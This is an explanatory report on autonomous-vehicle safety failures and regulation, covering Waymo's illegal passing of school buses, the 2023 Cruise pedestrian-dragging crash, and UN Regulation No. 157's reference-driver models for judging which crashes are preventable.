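There was no crash. The car had stopped, stayed stopped and sent the right question, so there is no sign of the August conflict here. The failure was in the human assistant's answer, "No", which the NTSB has not yet explained.

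Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the other vehicles passing the bus prompted the question. The NTSB's account gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the system treated other drivers' behaviour as a reason to doubt that the bus was loading. That would be reasonable at many obstacles but is risky around school buses, which many people pass illegally.

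Remote assistance means giving an automated vehicle information or advice, not steering it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes such a service for driverless trucks. The same collection of letters to Senator Edward Markey includes one from Waymo. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. They do not watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, an available assistant answers it, on average within seconds, and then moves on to another. The cars resolve most requests themselves before an answer arrives.

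In its letter, Waymo also explains that a car can reject advice and is designed to refuse an unsafe path. This protects the car from a bad suggestion, such as driving into a cyclist its sensors can detect, but may not protect it from false information. If the car accepts a wrong report that the bus has no active signals, it may treat the path past the bus as safe and legal.

A car could instead treat the answer as evidence and combine it with what its own sensors show. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are on, and assistants answer this question correctly 99% of the time. After one "No", the probability that the signals are on is still

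(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08,

or about one in twelve. If a second assistant independently gave the same answer, it would fall below one in a thousand. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake.

A wrong "No" from an assistant is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the car may then drive past children who are crossing, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a few seconds longer. It would therefore make sense for the car to act on a single "Yes" but send the question to a second assistant after a "No".

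In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* of 3 December 2025, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria the car or its remote assistants used to decide whether it could pass a stopped school bus.

Directions from people on the street can cause problems too. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall came after a collision. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but the officer then became temporarily obstructed. Unlike the answer in Austin, those directions may have been correct when the officer gave them.

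### Violations before and after the fix

Most of the public record comes from cameras on the Austin Independent School District's buses. On 20 November 2025, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

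In its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD stressed that five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its software updates. These five are weak evidence that the updates failed. The videos end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish the installation until 17 November, so some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The district still had good reason to complain if Waymo's letter gave the impression that the work was done.

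The later cases are stronger evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes one on 1 December, when a Waymo passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, 19 in the first three months and five in the next two. The rate had fallen, even allowing for the school holidays, but the violations had not stopped. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another case on 25 March.

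The rule conflict probably does not explain all of these cases. Waymo linked only 12 citations to it, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not linked to it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also met the Austin district in December to collect data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that its engineers were also working on how the cars recognise the signals.

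### Whether Waymo should have stopped driving at school times

The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Four days later, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email whether Waymo would do this and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to the recall but would not suspend service. It believed its updates were sufficient and its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

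Human drivers also often pass stopped buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus that the Waymo did. Peña said human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the district reduced the number.

These totals do not show who drives better, because there are far more human drivers. If the school year has 36 weeks, 10,000 violations a year is about 280 a week. Waymo's 1.5 a week would match the human rate if its cars made up about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If their share was smaller, they did worse. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but Waymo has not made the figure public. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Without the number of encounters, neither this estimate nor Waymo's claim is well supported.

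Koopman also pointed out that a human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is not exact, since one person could never drive as much as the whole fleet. But every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a fault can appear in thousands of cars at once. Koopman suggested less drastic measures than a full stop, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to route the cars away from school buses. Either would have reduced the risk while Waymo was checking whether its fix had worked.

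### The investigations in late 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

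NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how much the fix helped. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but the rate per mile could still have fallen, because the later period was longer and the fleet was driving more. Waymo's cars covered about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and more than 4 million by February 2026. If half the incidents fell in the nine weeks before the fix was complete, at 2 million miles a week, and half in the next 30 weeks, at 4 million, the rate per mile would have dropped by 85%.

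Even a drop that large would leave some incidents unexplained. If the old conflict caused them, the new priority order did not work as Waymo intended. But the order may have worked, and the incidents may have happened anyway because the cars missed the signals or received wrong advice.

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, the day of the Santa Monica collision, and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. It plans to issue safety recommendations but has not yet named a probable cause for the 12 January case or the other Austin incidents.

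## The Cruise crash of October 2023, a sequence the rules misjudged

Ranking "stay stopped" above "keep clear" protects children only if the car recognises that a school bus is loading. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when a car misjudges its situation. A driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. It stopped, then followed a rule about leaving the traffic lane after a collision, dragging the pedestrian, who was underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

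Most of the detail comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other, reconstructing the crash from the car's video and sensor data. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the reports' timelines and disputed some of their conclusions.

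### The sequence

At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light on the edge of Market Street. A human-driven Nissan was waiting in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars accelerated across the junction. On the far side, a pedestrian began crossing from the right against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

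The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
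| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph | |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled.

### What the car predicted

The Cruise car detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her. It predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived, which was correct but incomplete. It therefore accelerated by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing its lane.

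By 4.8 seconds before contact, the paths the Cruise car's software predicted for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, but did not check whether the pedestrian and the Nissan might hit each other. Mobileye's star-shape calculation has the same limitation.

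Some Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that a car hitting a pedestrian and throwing them into another lane is quite foreseeable. Engineers can have the robotaxi slow down when it predicts such a collision, even if they cannot tell where the person will land.

Koopman also argues that the car may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce their speed. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had held 13.5 mph after the pedestrian left its lane, and everything else had happened as it did, she would have landed about 13 metres ahead of it instead of 6.5. The car would then have had well over a second to respond and still stop in time.

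### Whether the car or an alert driver could have stopped

Exponent calculated that, at the car's actual speed, the software had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting her. She landed in the car's lane at that moment, so only an instant response would have been enough, but the software took another 0.53 seconds to respond.

A faster response could still have reduced her injuries. Exponent did not estimate by how much, but its figures allow a rough answer. If a command at the moment of landing would just have stopped the car, a command δ seconds later leaves it with a contact speed of

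√(2avδ),

where v is its speed and a its braking. With a = 8 m/s² and v = 8.2 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds gives about 8 mph and a delay of 0.25 seconds about 13 mph. At 8 mph the car would have had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it actually had.

For human drivers, Exponent used a response time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected hazard and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Braking to a stop takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver who responded only when the pedestrian landed in the lane could not have avoided her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and a driver surprised by that first collision would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

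That conclusion depends on the driver being surprised. A driver who had watched the pedestrian get stuck in the next lane, with the Nissan still accelerating towards her, might well have expected trouble. By Exponent's figures for an expected hazard, this driver would have needed 2.2 to 2.8 seconds and would have stopped just in time.

The software could have done so more easily, with about two seconds to spare if it had commanded braking when the Nissan hit her. Exponent's summary nevertheless says that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation. The published version is heavily redacted, as a comment from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out, so Exponent may have had a reason that the public cannot see.

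Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. He says Exponent treats the system as highly capable when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian based on a prediction, but compares it with an ordinary human when the car brakes too late.

The crash also shows that a response time depends on which event counts as the hazard. The Cruise car responded 0.53 seconds after the pedestrian landed in the lane, which is faster than Exponent's figures for people, but 2.65 seconds after the Nissan hit her, which is well within the human range for a surprise at night.

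### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software chose its response based on what the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it, and how severe the impact seemed. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person. The car had lost track of the pedestrian by then, but this cautious rule still classified her correctly.

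The software got the location of the impact wrong. It used lidar tracking data from just before the impact to work out which side of the car had made contact. The car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, which could detect only her raised leg. The leg was bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side impact, it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, so even the wrong rule should have kept it there. But its map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, so the software calculated that the car still had to move, and it set off 0.05 seconds after stopping.

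Quinn Emanuel quotes notes in which a Cruise manager planned to say that the car pulled over because remote assistance had called the crash a "minor collision". The remote assistants connected only after the car had started to pull over, so their description cannot have been the cause.

The car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) to find a place to stop. But her body was obstructing its wheels, and after about four seconds the software detected that they were turning unevenly. It applied its rule for mechanical faults and stopped the car, which ended the dragging, although the system had not recognised that anyone was underneath. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

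Exponent and Koopman agree that, in this part of the crash, an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the post-crash manoeuvre was meant to reduce safety risks and disruption. In many cases, the car would pull over out of traffic after a collision. This is sensible if it has only scraped another car, since a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and may cause a second crash.

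Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". The term can mislead because, as Koopman points out, the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

Cruise also had a practical reason to keep its cars out of the way. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise faced complaints about stranded cars, and accusations that they interfered with emergency vehicles, almost from the start of its service in 2022. Koopman suggests that public criticism may have led Cruise to program the immediate pullover, though neither commissioned report confirms this.

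### A complete rule set that was unsafe

Let s be the actual situation, c(s) the class that the car assigns to it, and R the table of responses. The car then does

R(c(s)).

A completeness check examines R and confirms that every class has a response. In the San Francisco crash, the car's table had separate responses for frontal and side impacts with a person. The frontal-impact response was the right one, but the car had the wrong class c(s) and used the side-impact response. The error was therefore in the classification, not in a gap in the logic or an unforeseen kind of collision, and a reviewer who had only the table could not have found it.

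Having a response for every case can even hide this kind of error. Exponent describes a system that estimates whether an impact was to the front, rear, left or right. If the system always picks one of the four, the table always gives a response, even when the only evidence is a single leg at the edge of a sensor's view. Adding a "location uncertain" class, with the response "stay still and ask for help", would cover cases where the evidence is poor, though the car would still have to detect that it was poor.

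The response for side impacts was also questionable in itself. The software had recorded that the car might have hit a person, and a person hit by the side of a car may end up beside or under its wheels. Exponent identified the software's error about the impact location as the root cause of the dragging. Koopman puts more weight on Cruise's decision to let a car move by itself after possibly hitting a pedestrian, and argues that it should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath.

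Koopman's rule is safer because it depends less on the classification. The car recorded the impact on the wrong side, but that error would not have mattered under Koopman's rule, because the car had lost track of a pedestrian and could not have established where she was.

Quinn Emanuel stresses that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian first. Koopman calls this narrowly true but says an automated car must still respond reasonably to other people's mistakes. The Nissan's driver also did not cause the Cruise car to start moving again.

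Both analyses have limits. Cruise paid for the two reports, and Koopman relied on their published versions without access to the full data.

### What the recall changed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 driverless systems. According to the recall report, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the update. The report does not describe how the new logic works. The software may locate impacts more accurately, which would leave the pullover rule much as it was. Or it may keep the car still after more kinds of collision, which would have drawbacks in other situations.

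A car that stays put after a minor scrape may hold up an ambulance, or another vehicle may run into it. On a railway crossing, staying could be worse than moving. A rule to stay put therefore needs exceptions, and the car must classify its situation correctly to apply them.

Waiting for a remote assistant would often be a reasonable compromise. In San Francisco, assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact, and one later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the car's bonnet. If the car had waited, the assistants could have told it not to move. The delay would be longer if many cars needed help at once, as Waymo's did in the 2025 power cut.

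After hitting someone, a car and its operator should do more than keep still. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash, and the responders then asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed the pedestrian.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise (2023) estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a small fleet would rarely have such a collision, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's cars were driving by early 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

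### Two collisions with one towed pickup

Ten weeks after the Cruise crash, two Waymo cars in Phoenix misjudged a much less dangerous situation. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck driving straight along a centre turn lane on 11 December 2023. The truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo approaching from behind in that lane wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it.

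The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both Waymos were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that neither car had passengers and attributes the collisions to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

Waymo did not publish what its software wrongly predicted, but geometry suggests one possibility. Suppose the software predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was pointing, 10 degrees towards the turn lane. At 10 m/s, it would have predicted a sideways speed of about 1.7 m/s, so a pickup sticking out by 2 metres would have seemed likely to clear the lane in just over a second. The pickup was actually following the tow truck and kept its position in the lane.

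As in San Francisco, the car had to account for how two other road users affected each other. A driver who sees a tow truck knows that the towed vehicle will follow the truck, whichever way the vehicle is facing.

Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, which is plausible, but both cars ran the same software, so the second collision was not independent of the first. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

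### The end of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said one reason was that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

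By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had shut down its business and none of its automated driving software was in use on public roads, so there is little public evidence of how well the revised post-crash response would have worked in ordinary traffic.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing document for its investigation, lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. The agency had opened the case to find out whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but closed it without deciding. The recall dealt only with what a car did after a collision, and it applied only to Cruise's software, so the case produced no post-crash requirement for other companies.

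## UN Regulation No. 157 and its list of avoidable crashes

The Cruise recall changed one company's software after a crash. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations approve a system before manufacturers can sell it, so the rules have to specify in advance which crashes it must avoid. UN Regulation No. 157 specifies them for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over.

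The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows speeds up to 130 km/h and some lane changes. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, which excludes the crossroads and most of the other situations described so far.

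### From a general duty to a test

The regulation sets a general duty that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The system must also avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another, a requirement much like the fifth rule of Mobileye's model.

An examiner cannot test this duty until somebody defines "preventable". The regulation does so directly for some situations. For example, the system must stop behind a stationary vehicle, and it must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too closely. For cut-ins, a formula determines which collisions the system must avoid.

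In other conditions, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex offers guidance on what such a driver could manage in three critical scenarios:

- Cut-in: a vehicle from the next lane suddenly merges in front of the car.
- Cut-out: the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which may reveal a stationary vehicle.
- Deceleration: the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

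Engineers simulate a scenario with a reference driver in place of the automated system. If the reference driver avoids a crash, the scenario counts as preventable and the system should avoid the crash too. If the reference driver crashes, the scenario counts as unpreventable, although under the regulation automated systems should still avoid some of these crashes.

### Two reference drivers

The annex describes two reference drivers and allows either as guidance. Both can brake but not steer. "Performance model 1" reacts at fixed thresholds, so it can be called the threshold model. These are its values for a cut-in:

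| Part of the response | Value |
|---|---|
| Sideways movement it treats as normal | up to 0.375 m from the lane centre |
| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 s |
| Further delay before braking | 0.75 s |
| Time to build up full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) |
| Time to collision below which it brakes | 2 s |

Its response time is therefore 1.15 seconds, counted from when the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. When the car ahead brakes, the count starts once that car's deceleration exceeds 5 m/s².

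"Performance model 2" is the fuzzy safety model, which Mattas, Albano and colleagues developed at the European Commission's research centre and described in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). Fuzzy logic lets a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The model can therefore brake gently for a slight risk and harder for a serious one.

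For a cut-in, it first checks whether the other car is slower, is moving towards its lane, and would get there before the automated car had passed. If so, it calculates two values:

- The proactive value P measures how hard it would be to stop if the other car braked at 7 m/s².
- The critical value C measures how close a collision is if both cars carry on as they are.

The model then brakes, in m/s², at

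4P if C = 0, and 4 + 2C if C > 0.

It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. Its response time is 0.75 seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the other car at 20 m/s. The proactive value starts to rise when the gap falls below about 110 metres and reaches 1 at about 71 metres. The critical value stays at zero until the gap falls below 20 metres. If the other car starts to cut in when the gap is 90 metres, the model brakes at about 2 m/s², long before the critical value starts to rise.

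### One cut-in with numbers

The regulation's cut-in formula uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed v. The system must avoid the collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking,

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The formula describes a car that responds in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². It applies only if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

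With the speeds above, v is 10 m/s and the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The limits for the reference drivers are different. The table gives the smallest gap at which a crash is avoidable for two cars 1.8 metres wide in lanes 3.5 metres wide, if the other car starts from the centre of its lane and moves across at a constant speed. Each gap is calculated at the 0.3-metre point, as if the automated car had not yet braked.

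| Standard | Moving across at 1 m/s | Moving across at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 11.8 m | 11.8 m |
| Threshold model | 13.2 m | 15.8 m |
| Fuzzy safety model | 6.7 m | 10.5 m |

At 1 m/s and a gap of 10 metres, the fuzzy safety model avoids the crash, but the threshold model hits the other car while travelling about 7 m/s faster than it. Whether the crash is preventable therefore depends on which model is used as the reference driver. The formula does not require the system to avoid this crash, but it does require avoidance at 12.5 metres, where the threshold model would also crash.

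The fuzzy safety model does better here despite its weaker brakes because it reacts to the first sideways movement and starts braking about 0.8 seconds before the threshold model. At this closing speed, the gap shrinks by a metre every tenth of a second, so whether a crash counts as avoidable depends more on when the hazard is deemed perceptible than on the difference in braking strength.

### How the reference drivers compare with people

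Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each one, a slower car had cut in abruptly and an undistracted driver had avoided it by braking. The researchers replaced the driver's recorded reaction with each model's response. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

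| | Threshold model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The threshold model's three crashes happened when the other car cut in quickly. The model's position threshold and response time are fixed, so a fast cut-in leaves it less room, as the table above shows. Unlike people, it does not respond sooner in urgent situations, and Olleja and colleagues conclude that it does not represent a competent and careful driver, as it is supposed to.

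The fuzzy safety model, by contrast, can brake too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues also cite a finding by Mattas and colleagues that in ordinary motorway traffic the model often braked for cars that never left their lanes.

If the reference driver is too slow, crashes that a careful person would have avoided count as unavoidable, but a driver that is too cautious may set a standard that a person could not meet. For example, if a car drifts slightly within its lane and then cuts in sharply two seconds later, the fuzzy safety model may class the crash as preventable because it had already slowed down for the drift, which a careful human would reasonably have ignored.

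The sample includes only near-crashes in which the driver braked successfully, so it cannot show how often people fail in such situations. It also skews young, with two-thirds of the drivers under 35. But all 38 drivers avoided a crash, and a model of a careful driver should at least match them.

### Situations the three scenarios leave out

None of the three scenarios includes a vehicle behind the automated car. Suppose the car slows from 30 to 20 m/s for the cut-in, and a truck behind it brakes in the same way but 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by 10 × 1.5 = 15 metres, so a truck following 12 metres behind hits the car. The simulation still classes the cut-in as preventable, because it checks only for a collision with the car in front.

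The scenarios also leave out the adjacent lane. The reference drivers cannot steer, so a cut-in that a car could avoid only by swerving counts as unpreventable even when that lane is empty. The scenarios omit combinations as well, such as cars cutting in from both sides or a cut-in just as the lead car brakes.

Other parts of the regulation cover some of this. A system may swerve across a lane marking in an emergency only if this is at least as safe as braking, causes no other collision and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably. In a routine lane change, it must not make a vehicle approaching from behind in the new lane brake harder than 3 m/s². *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) used the fuzzy safety model as the driver behind, to grade how difficult a lane change was for that driver. The same method could grade an emergency stop.

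The general duty is meant to cover the remaining cases. Like "otherwise, brake", it leaves no case without a rule, but it sets a standard without specifying an action. It also leaves the truck case unclear, because the regulation does not define "causing" another collision. In Mobileye's model, the truck driver would be responsible for following too closely. If the automated car counts as causing the second collision, the general duty does not require it to brake for the cut-in. But the cut-in formula has no exception for a truck behind, so the two provisions could conflict at a gap of 12 metres or more.

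*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that the open-source driving software Autoware completed 108 cut-in runs without a collision. It rates 98 of those runs "Ultra-Conservative", based on the time to collision that Autoware maintained. These results are good evidence about cut-ins by one car, but weak evidence about what happens to a truck close behind a car that drives so cautiously.

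### Assigning responsibility in generated crashes

Researchers can also use a program to search for crashes instead of using a fixed list. Many of the crashes it finds will be useless as evidence, because no driver could have avoided them. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the regulation's reference drivers to separate these unavoidable crashes from real failures.

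Their program, CARS, picks a nearby vehicle and steers it into conflict with the automated car, within realistic limits on acceleration. After a crash, it replays the other vehicle's movements exactly but gives control of the automated car's speed to a reference driver. The crash counts as the automated system's responsibility if

the system crashes ∧ the reference driver does not.

CARS produced 408 crashes in simulations based on recorded city traffic. The fuzzy safety model would have avoided 88.7% of them, a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver 79.7%, and a driver based on Mobileye's model 97.1%. All three would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, responsibility depends on the choice of reference driver.

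Xiao and colleagues treat 88.7% as a minimum for the share of these crashes that were avoidable at all, because any crash that braking alone would have prevented was avoidable. The share that a careful person would have avoided could be lower, since the fuzzy safety model often brakes before people do. The percentages also can't be applied to real crashes, because a program designed these ones to be avoidable.

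Xiao and colleagues state three main limits. Their reference drivers only brake, which suits conflicts along a lane better than those at a roundabout, where the fuzzy safety model's figure fell to 57.5%. Only one vehicle at a time acts as the adversary, so the program does not test coordinated threats. The simulations include only vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists would need different assumptions about movement and responsibility.

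### ISO 21448 and hazards nobody has listed

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a sensor may miss a pedestrian in fog, or a rule may prescribe the wrong action in an unforeseen situation. Regulation No. 157 requires its assessors to be competent in an earlier version of the standard.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They should also search for unknown hazardous scenarios so that they can deal with those too, for example by driving on public roads or randomly varying conditions in simulation. The aim is to make the remaining risk acceptably small.

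A list of scenarios cannot rule out unknown hazards, because it includes only situations that someone foresaw. Adding the truck to the cut-in scenario would close one gap but would not show how many others there are.

The usual reply is that developers don't need to prove that nothing is missing. They only need to show statistically that what is missing is rare. If n randomly chosen hours of driving reveal no new hazard, then with 95% confidence the rate of new hazards is below about

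3 / n per hour.

A million hours without a surprise would therefore put the rate below three per million hours. The Good–Turing estimate, another standard method, is based on how often each type of encounter has appeared. Suppose engineers sort 100,000 recorded encounters into types, and 50 of the types appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is a new type is then roughly 50 / 100,000, or 1 in 2,000. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would meet about five new types daily, though most would probably be harmless.

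This reply is sound only if the sample resembles the traffic the cars will meet. A new city or a software update can invalidate the sample, as Waymo's August 2025 release did for school buses. The result also depends on how engineers define a type. If they treat all cut-ins as one type, a cut-in with a truck close behind will not count as new. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) used four reference models, including the fuzzy safety model, to show that the effect of such choices depends on the system being tested.

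Regulation No. 157 requires a manufacturer to show that its system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. Regulators may set minimum thresholds for test coverage. They check the manufacturer's analysis by sampling selected hazards, so they may miss a gap that the manufacturer has also missed.

### The wider UN regulation

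Lane keeping on a motorway has few enough scenarios for a list to be useful. For driverless cars in cities, the UN has relied more on a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a UN Regulation, used for approving vehicles before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, lists what the parallel text requires of manufacturers:

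- a safety management system, meaning procedures for managing risk throughout the company
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case for the whole driving task
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service

The UN Regulation received the number 185 in final edits, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it under that number. In June, Britain's transport ministry expected it to come into force in early 2027, so manufacturers cannot yet rely on it for approvals. It does not simply replace Regulation No. 157, which the Council of the EU listed for possible amendment at the same June session.

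The new regulation still contains performance requirements, and its general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. The main change is that the manufacturer has to organise the argument that its system meets them. For the truck, a safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Emergency braking does not create an unreasonable risk for vehicles behind |
| Argument | The car tracks the vehicle behind, leaves more room ahead when that vehicle is too close, and so rarely has to brake hard |
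| Evidence | Simulations with followers at many distances, track tests, and rear-end crash rates from the fleet |

A safety case can therefore cover a situation that no regulator listed, but it can also leave out a situation, and that may be harder to notice than a missing row in a table. Two companies may argue for different levels of caution, and the authority has to judge whether each is good enough. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

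### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

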